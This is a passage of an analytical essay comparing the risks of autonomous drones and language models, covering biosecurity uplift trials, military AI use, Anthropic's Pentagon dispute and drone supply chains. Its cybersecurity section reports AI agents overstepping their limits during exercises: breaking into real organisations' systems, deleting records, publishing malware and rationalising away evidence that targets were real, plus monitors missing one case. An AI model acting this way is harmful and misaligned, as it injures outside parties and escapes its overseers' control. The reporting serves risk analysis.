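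Kallenborn lists a similar risk among the reasons armies may hesitate, because a coding error could turn a swarm on its own side's troops or civilians. Klare goes further and fears "emergent behavior", in which drones that follow simple rules produce tactics nobody programmed. He wonders whether a "group-mind" might ignore an order to return to base. Complicated software does behave unexpectedly, but Weber is right that unexpected effects are not intentions. An ordinary bug, which engineers can at least look for, is enough to explain the danger when 1,000 copies of the software share it.

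Human soldiers make correlated errors too, since a thousand of them may act on the same false intelligence or obey the same unlawful order. However, they see different things when they arrive, and some may notice that the supposed barracks is a school. An army could recover part of that protection by using different software in different drones, or by launching them in small waves and checking the results between waves. Both would sacrifice some of the speed and low cost that made the drones attractive.

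### Soldiers who might refuse

An army may refuse to attack its own people, which is a real but unreliable check on rulers. In August 1991, Soviet special forces did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people or more.

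Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that robots would remove this check, because a dictator could use them without fearing that the troops would turn on him. A few months later, it wrote to Russell to ask for his support. Russell recalls that the letter described human compassion as "an important check on the killing of civilians". He also notes that humans had committed all the atrocities the organisation had investigated in more than four decades.

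In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to people who want to seize power. Such people have always needed many others to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could remove that need. One reader in the LessWrong debate thought the most worrying use of drones was to suppress a country's own population, ahead of terrorism or war. This is probably the best version of premise 4, because a government has the money and factories that small groups lack, and it doesn't have to smuggle the drones into the country.

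The usual reply is that autonomous force still needs people. Technicians have to charge and repair the drones, drivers have to move them, engineers have to update the software, and someone has to give the order. Any of these people can refuse, and the drones cannot keep flying for long without technicians. King's point about dependence on other weapons also applies here, since drones can clear a square but cannot run a ministry or question a prisoner.

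These support workers, however, are less able than soldiers facing a crowd to prevent an attack by refusing to take part. A soldier can see whom he is about to shoot and can refuse at that moment, while a technician may have finished her work weeks earlier, believing the drones were for a border patrol. By the time she learns of the massacre, she can only help prevent another by refusing further work. Support workers can therefore stop a long campaign of repression more easily than a first attack with drones already in storage.

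The number of people a force needs also matters. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers has to draw them from the population he wants to suppress, and some will have relatives in the crowd. If he needs only 200 technicians and commanders, he can choose them for loyalty and pay them extremely well. Refusal also spreads among soldiers who see their comrades lower their weapons, whereas a drone fleet carries out the commands of whoever controls it. That would worry a cautious dictator too, because one or two people with the right access could mutiny without the support of a regiment.

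## Whether language models still need a person to do harm

The drones that Stuart Russell fears need almost no human involvement after launch. According to premise 1, a language model always needs a person to act on its text. Noah Smith dropped the general version of that claim after seeing models write and run code, and developers have since connected models to other tools as well.

A language model's text can lead to an injury if a person follows its advice, a computer executes it, or a machine such as a drone receives it as an order. The premise that a model needs a person to do harm describes only the first case, and even then the person is not always a safeguard.

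### Text that a person reads

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversation with ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If the parents are right, Adam both acted on the text and was harmed by it, and he needed no intention to hurt anyone else, no skill and no materials.

It is much harder to show that models can persuade people to attack others. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 British adults and reported in *Science* in December 2025 that conversation with a model shifted people's political opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings matter for elections, but changing someone's opinion about a policy is very different from persuading them to kill.

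Biosecurity researchers worry more about instruction, because a pathogen could kill far more people than its maker could kill by any other means. They want to know whether a model can make up for a person's lack of years of training. Several groups have tested this by having novices work with harmless materials.

The largest laboratory trial found that access to language models had little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their misuse filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making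 a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did help people get further before failing. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

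Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping. A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project.

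A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), puts more of the blame on bad advice. Researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right materials. Many of them had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

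Better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the result weakens the idea that poor lab technique alone held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

Current models still make many mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan routine work with DNA. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score in October, at 30.6%. Given ten attempts at each of 50 planning problems, it solved 36 of them at least once. An experienced biologist might be able to pick out the good plan among ten, but a novice probably could not. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that experts still need to review what the models produce.

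Models help far more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use a model.

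In the same study, models working alone often did better on these problems than novices who used them. This is some evidence against premise 1, which assumes that the human reader makes the text effective.

Smaller and second-hand reports give a more worrying picture of laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory to carry out a harmless three-day procedure. On their first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about a quarter of the time.

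According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The institute also says that novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. The result about plans fits with the larger trial, since writing a feasible plan comes before carrying it out and is easier. Working scientists seem to notice a similar gap. In a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

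Even a large gain in skill might not raise the danger proportionally. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Few people want to start an epidemic, and learning laboratory skills from a model does not give someone a motive. Still, doubling the risk of an event that could kill millions would be very serious.

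For biology, premise 1 was still roughly right about the models of mid-2025. A person had to read the text, judge it and do weeks of physical work, and most people failed. Nobody has published a trial of that size with the models of late 2026.

### Code that runs without a reader

In 2026 several models broke into the computers of real organisations while no person was reading their output. Anthropic disclosed three of these cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found a fourth in August and analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

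All four happened during security exercises. Testers gave Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve secret text from a target computer. They also told it that it had no internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the model alternated between writing out its reasoning and issuing commands, with no human turn in between.

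- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public store of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's database.
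- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it concluded that the internet it had reached was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In the Opus 4.7 case, people had chosen a fictional company as the target, but the model selected a real one by mistake because their names were alike. Nobody checked the match before the attack. A drone using facial recognition might similarly mistake one man for another because their faces are alike.

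These cases are weaker evidence of independent action than they first appear, because people had told the models to break into something and had removed the safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, did not hide what they were doing and did not work with other copies. Nobody was physically hurt. The testers intended an attack, but it was the models that persisted and were mistaken about the target.

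Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that this claim came partly from biased reasoning, because the models explained away good evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

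This can also happen without a wrongly configured connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute. Testers there had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, but the model took a series of actions online that they had not authorised.

A computer intrusion can injure people only by disrupting something they physically depend on. In June 2024, criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. People carried out that attack, but an AI agent able to do the same would not need a person to read its commands. Such an attack would still kill less directly and less reliably than a drone strike, because most patients whose tests are late survive.

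Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks by themselves, could be worse than armed drones. They write that a physical weapon outside an army's control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, or breaks down without maintenance, so losing control of one is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Software doesn't need these supplies and can copy itself to new computers.

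They also think governments have strong reasons to point such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians gives them leverage over an enemy. A weaker state might even set an agent to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed or cut off. The paper recommends that governments keep these agents from spreading, research defences against them, and maintain manual backups for essential services.

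The comparison somewhat understates the risk from drones, since it sets one stray drone against software that copies itself. Russell worries about thousands of drones working as their owners intend, which can kill a great many people before any of them needs maintenance. Software also has limits. The strongest models run only on expensive computers, which restricts where a copy could go, and defenders who understand a flaw can often fix it everywhere with one update.

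In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the hardest part to automate was deciding what to do inside a real, untidy network. That obstacle looks smaller after Anthropic's incidents, in which its models worked for many hours against systems that nobody had prepared for them. But each run involved one copy of one model, so the incidents do not test the claim about self-spreading software, on which the catastrophic version of the argument depends.

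### Orders passed to machines

Armed forces mostly use language models for decision support, to help staff read, summarise and plan. The best-known example is their use in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that US commanders used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. According to the Washington Post, the Maven software, with Claude built into it, proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates.

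Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in the region, confirmed in March that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data. He did not name Claude, and he said that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. It is therefore well established that AI helped to prepare the strikes, and fairly well established that Claude was part of the system. The public accounts do not make clear which proposals came from a language model and which came from older image-recognition software or a database, and they do not show that a model ordered an attack.

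On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry blamed American officers' use of outdated target data. Officers could make such a mistake without a language model, but the case shows a danger in using one to rank targets, because a model working from an old database will repeat the database's mistakes in a clear and confident summary.

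Companies have also used language models to direct machines in demonstrations. Wired has described one by the American defence company Anduril in which a language model relayed commands to aircraft. In February 2026, Wired reported on a test by Scout AI, a Californian start-up, in which an operator gave a written order to destroy a blue truck at a stated distance from an airfield. A large model turned the order into instructions for smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones. The drones searched for the truck, and one flew at it and blew it up.

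In Scout AI's test, the large model's text went to the drones without a person reading it and led to physical force within minutes, so Premise 1 fails here. However, the operator had specified a particular truck, so the system would probably fall outside the characterisation of autonomous weapons that states agreed in September. If the operator had written "any truck near the airfield", the same equipment would have fallen within it. The wording of an order can therefore determine whether a weapon commanded by a language model is guided or autonomous.

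A language model is still a poor choice for the last seconds of an attack. Large models can take seconds to answer, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second may pass its target in that time. They also need more computing power than a small drone can carry. Scout AI therefore put smaller models on the vehicles and used the large model to turn a commander's intention into a task for each machine, which a junior officer might otherwise do.

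### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American courts have already taken up the question of whether a language model may run a weapon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed some of its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

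In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to describe what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

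Amodei wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that leading models were not yet reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier could not dictate how it made operational decisions. So the dispute was more about who should have the power to rule out a weapon than about any weapon being planned.

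OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the terms barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because the department can change its own policy. The episode also shows that one developer's refusal achieves little when a competitor can offer a similar model.

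Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different legal powers against it. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other power. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

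A language model's developer trains each new version and can make it refuse tasks, whereas a company that has sold a missile usually cannot change what it will hit. Anthropic had told the courts that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the military's own systems, which limits the risk of refusal to later versions. But the military would want later versions, since a model becomes outdated within months. The court accepted that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic's control over what Claude will do as a threat, although Anthropic regards it as a safeguard.

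On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens every defence contractor.

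By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, and no court has decided whether a language model should be allowed to control a weapon.

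### Drones, chatbots and agents compared

The table compares an armed drone that selects its own target with two ways of using a language model. A model that passes orders to armed drones belongs mostly in the drone's column, because its output is then an attack. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| | Drone with onboard targeting | Chatbot that a person reads | Agent that runs code |
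|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between output and injury | None that a person takes | Someone must believe the text and act on it, sometimes for weeks | None before a computer is damaged, then a service that people depend on must fail |
| Skill the user needs | Little to launch, more to obtain and maintain | Little to ask, a great deal for laboratory work | Little to set a goal, more to get round safeguards |
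| Cost of another copy | About $500 for a small attack drone | Close to nothing for the text | Close to nothing for the file, much more for the computers that run it |
| Where the developer can intervene | In design and sale, rarely after launch | In training and at every request, unless the model's weights are public | The same, and also by blocking commands during a run |
| Ability to recall | None without a radio link | Nobody can make a reader forget, but the reader can stop | An operator can end a run, but not always undo it or find stray copies |
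| Traceability | Wreckage, if investigators can reach and read it | Records of the conversation, if the developer hosts the model | Detailed records, if someone keeps them and looks |
| Worst case | Thousands of deaths in one attack, more if it starts a war | A pandemic that kills millions | Long failures of power, water or hospitals across a country |

Language-model agents can act without a person reading the model's output first, which removes a pause in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. But an agent still needs something dangerous to act through. It has to find a hospital, a water pump or a weapon that it can reach through a network, whereas a drone carries its own explosive. Most computers are not connected to anything that could kill a person, so most successful intrusions will injure nobody.

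The largest remaining advantage of language models is that their developers have chances to intervene, although this depends on monitoring that works. Anthropic tested its monitors on the 2026 incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. The advantage largely disappears for open-weight models, because no developer can watch a model that somebody has downloaded and runs privately.

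Keeping records also does not guarantee that harm is found quickly. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A drone strike on a petrol station is obvious within seconds, even if nobody can say who or what chose the target, but a company may not know for months that an agent has copied its data.

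## Parts, factories and chips as a limit

Anyone who has a drone's targeting software can copy it for almost nothing, but somebody has to build each drone, move it within range of a target and replace it after one attack. People who consider software the greater danger often rely on this difference. These physical requirements limit how many drones an attacker can use much more than whether an attacker can get one.

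### Fixed cost and cost per unit

Developing targeting software requires spending on developers, computers and labelled images, but each extra copy costs almost nothing. Each drone might cost $500 to make, so a thousand would cost $500,000 and a million would cost $500 million, not including development, transport, storage or crews.

The next table adds an invented $10 million for developing the software.

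| Drones | Hardware | Software | Total cost per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.5 million | $10 million | $10,500 |
| 20,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 million | $10 million | $510 |

Someone who steals or downloads working software saves 95% of the cost of a thousand drones, but only 2% of the cost of a million. Leaked software therefore helps small attackers most, while large attackers still have to pay for the hardware, which is most of their cost. On these numbers, Stuart Russell's proposed ban on the physical weapons would do more to prevent very large attacks than small ones.

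The $500 figure is also rather low. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that quoted prices often leave out labour, the pilot's equipment and explosives. The US Army's budget request for 2026 lists a set of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 a drone. At that price, a million drones would cost about $5.8 billion.

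A language model has a far larger fixed cost. Training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, though copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Running a large model requires a server full of specialised chips. If the server costs $300,000, the same money would buy 600 drones at $500 each. But the server can answer many people at once, day after day, and its owner can rent it out by the hour, while most small attack drones destroy themselves in their only attack. Software has a physical limit too, because running a million agents at once would take an enormous number of chips and a lot of electricity.

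Drones also need crews, and pilots take time to train. Tollast reports that computers that let a drone navigate without GPS or a radio link reduce the training its operator needs. Onboard targeting could remove the need for pilots, and an army short of them would then be limited mainly by its factories.

### How many drones countries make

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine assembled about 600,000 of them in 2023, according to Tollast. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine has made 8–9 million FPV drones this year") puts 2026 output at about fourteen times that number.

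The table gives the latest figures for several countries. The Ukrainian figure is President Volodymyr Zelensky's, reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The Russian figure is from Ukrainian military intelligence, reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. The other figures come from Tollast.

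| Country | Output | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million | Drones of all kinds, July 2026 |
| Russia | 10,000 a month | Probably only larger, long-range drones, October 2026 |
| United States | 48,000 a year | Small multirotor drones from three leading makers, July 2025 |
| Taiwan | 10,000 in 2025 | Tactical drones |
| China | No total given | About 80% of the world market for small multirotor drones and their parts |

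Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate both its own output and the Russian threat, and headlines can be inaccurate too. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) cites a ministry statement that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, and in deliveries rather than production. But even if Ukraine makes only half as many drones as Zelensky says, it makes a million in about ten weeks. The American figure is less than two days of the output he claims, although American output has probably grown since mid-2025.

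Russia also makes FPV drones in very large numbers, which the figure in the table seems to leave out. It has ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026, which Ukrainian intelligence sees as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

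However, money cannot remove every bottleneck quickly. Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply bodies for 28,000 more long-range drones a year. According to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), the plant could raise output by 78%, but not until 2029.

Almost all the drones these factories make are piloted. Tollast found in 2025 that only a small percentage of the tactical drones in the war could even lock on to a target by themselves. The output figures therefore show how many autonomous weapons a country could make if it fitted each drone with a suitable computer and software.

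Stored drones also go out of date. Ukrainian makers redesign theirs within days when the enemy changes its jamming, so a million drones stored for two years might do badly at the front. They would be more effective in a massacre of civilians, who have no jammers.

### Where the parts come from

The table groups a drone's parts into broad classes. It draws on CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, Tollast, and an Associated Press report, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026).

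| Class of part | Where production is concentrated | Civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and magnets | China makes about 90% of the strongest magnets | Electric cars, wind turbines |
| Batteries | China processes about two thirds of the lithium and over 70% of the graphite | Phones, cars, power tools |
| Cameras | Several countries make ordinary ones, while thermal ones rely heavily on Chinese lenses and sensors | Phones, security, firefighting |
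| Radios | China makes most of the cheap ones | Hobby drones, broadcasting |
| Onboard computers | Chip factories across East Asia and Europe, increasingly in China | Robots, cars, household machines |
| Explosives | Many countries have their own makers | Mining, demolition |

Nearly every country requires a license to make, buy or store explosives. No comparable rules cover an armed drone's other parts, which companies buy by the million for ordinary products.

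Estimates of how far Ukraine depends on China for drone parts vary widely because they measure different things. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that nearly 97% of Ukrainian producers name China as a primary source of imports, but this figure doesn't measure how much they buy there. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that the share of Ukraine's drones that rely on Chinese parts fell from nearly all in the first year of the war to around 38% in 2025. Ukrainian customs data show that the share of imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from almost 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. But Kullab warns that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely Chinese parts sent indirectly.

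Even a part made in Ukraine may contain Chinese material. The Ukrainian company Vyriy once relied on China for nearly 90% of the components in its attack drones and now gets 70% to 80% of them from Ukraine, but Ukrainian motors still need imported magnets and Ukrainian batteries need imported cells. Tollast cites a 2024 American survey of 200 companies in which 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

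Alternatives to Chinese parts cost more. A Chinese motor costs about $70 and a Ukrainian one about $150, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). One expert told Tollast that magnets from outside China would cost ten times as much. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told the Associated Press that switching completely to Western parts might make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by roughly as much. A 60% price increase would reduce the number of drones a fixed budget could buy by only about 38%, so his estimate implies that factories would also run out of parts.

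### Uranium, AI chips and magnets

A part is a useful chokepoint if the weapon cannot work without it, few suppliers make it, and civilians buy so little of it that a diverted shipment stands out. Highly enriched uranium nearly meets all three conditions. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it takes large, specialised plants, and civilians need very little of the result. Plutonium, the main alternative for a nuclear weapon, also takes large plants to produce. International inspectors account for both materials in most countries. This system has failed several times, most seriously when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no armed group is known to have built one.

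Advanced AI chips meet the first two conditions. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Developers need many thousands of these chips to train a leading model. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules. But civilian demand is huge, and smugglers have moved chips through other countries. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of a large one run at once, but they cannot recall a model that its developer has already published.

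The magnets in drone motors could be a similar chokepoint, since nine tenths of them come from one country. CSIS warns that a single export restriction could disrupt both military and civilian production. But the quantities a swarm needs are small enough to be hard to control. A small motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a drone with four motors might need 40 grams. A thousand drones would need 40 kilograms, about as much as a few dozen electric cars, and customs officers would not notice if that amount went missing.

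A million drones need 40 tonnes of magnets, and ten million need 400. Tollast expected European factories alone to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025, and the world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year. China could deprive a country's drone makers of magnets by refusing to sell that country any, but this would also harm its carmakers, and China could not easily cut off the drone makers alone. Armed groups need so few magnets that a general shortage would not stop them.

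Thermal cameras are closer to being a limit. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, a Ukrainian camera maker, estimates that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and that Ukraine needs 4 million. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine uses up Europe’s yearly supply of thermal sensors*, reports that Ukraine uses a year of European production in about five months. By Taganskyi's estimate, that would be roughly 1.4 million sensors a year, far fewer than he says Ukraine needs. Two Ukrainian firms plan to build plants in the West, so the shortage may ease. It mainly restricts fighting at night, because ordinary cameras work by day.

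The onboard computer seems a better target for arms control, because it is the part that makes a drone autonomous. However, the drone at Zaporizhzhia used a small commercial computer, not the kind of chip that developers use to train language models, although Nvidia makes both. Companies put small computers like this into robots and cameras, so a rule strict enough to keep them out of weapons would also restrict a vast number of harmless machines.

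| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI training chips | Drone parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few states, in large plants | Mostly one manufacturer | Thousands of companies, many of them in China |
| Civilian demand | Very small | Very large, mostly from data centres | Enormous, from many industries |
| Who watches | International inspectors | Export officials and the chip companies | Customs officers, who see ordinary goods |
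| What controls can do | Keep the weapon from most states and, so far, from every armed group | Slow the training and large-scale running of models | Delay large orders and raise their price |

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute compared autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons during the November 2026 talks in Geneva. She told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even make. She is right about access, but a single nuclear weapon is catastrophic, whereas a drone attack would need a very large number of drones to be comparable, if it ever could be. Parts can be scarce for someone who wants a million drones even when nobody can stop a small buyer from getting them.

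### How controls on parts have worked

China's restrictions on exports to Ukraine are the clearest test, because Ukraine wanted huge numbers of drones and China could limit the supply. Beijing has tightened its rules several times since 2023. Tollast cites reports that the prices of some components had tripled by early 2024, and that Russian buyers had outbid Ukrainians for fibre-optic cable after suppliers had accepted the Ukrainian offers. RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales* describes soldiers running short of Chinese quadcopters.

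Ukraine's output of FPV drones rose about fourteenfold between 2023 and 2026, although CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* argued that the restrictions were weakening the country's ability to make drones. The restrictions cannot have been much of a barrier if output grew that much, though Ukraine might have made even more without them. According to Kullab, they caused delays, raised costs and pushed companies towards intermediaries in third countries. The higher prices also left less money for other weapons.

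China also did not apply its restrictions evenly. In the first half of 2024 it shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia, which Tollast calculates was 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases. Zelensky told an interviewer that China was only "slightly" on Russia's side, but that even slight support means a lot from a country of its size.

American rules are mostly meant instead to protect the United States from spying and from dependence on a rival. A law from 2019 bars the US military from buying drones with Chinese cameras, radios or flight controllers. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made models for the American market, but models already on sale could stay. These rules do nothing to stop an attacker abroad, and they can leave American makers exposed to supply cuts. In December 2024, China cut off batteries to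 the American drone company Skydio.

Europe found it hard to do without Chinese parts even when it was paying for them. In August 2026, CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* reported that Kyiv had secured an exemption from EU rules so it could buy drone components from China. In *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, Hood sees the waiver as a sign of Ukraine's dependence on Beijing.

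Western sanctions have made Russia pay more and wait longer for electronics, but Russian drones still contain Western chips. At the Warsaw Security Forum, the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO displayed a Geran-2, one of Russia's long-range attack drones. Its Western chips had reached Russia through China, according to UNITED24 Media's *What's Inside a Russian Drone?*. Such chips are small and cheap, and a single batch can pass through several distributors, so a manufacturer that refuses to sell to Russia may not know who ends up with its chips.

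Sanctions may also have strengthened China's position. Experts told Kullab that Russia depends even more on Chinese parts than Ukraine does, partly because sanctions cut Russia off from other markets. The Chinese government therefore controls a chokepoint for large-scale drone production, but it has not chosen to use it against Russia. A plan to limit autonomous weapons through their parts would need China's cooperation.

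Higher prices also affect large buyers more than small ones. If controls tripled the price of a $500 drone, five drones would cost an extra $5,000, and a thousand would cost an extra $1 million, which a well-funded armed group might still be able to pay. A million drones would cost an extra $1 billion.

### What parts from wreckage can prove

Investigators can often identify a part's maker from the wreckage. Finding out who sold it to the attacker is harder, and the part alone rarely proves who launched the drone.

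*A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, October 2026) describes an unusually successful trace, in which journalists identified the maker of a radio modem from a Geran-5, another Russian attack drone. They posed as a supplier to the Russian military and asked the company for 500 more. It did not object to the military use, and sent an invoice for $2.87 million and details of three bank accounts. Each modem cost about $5,700, as much as eleven FPV drones at $500 each.

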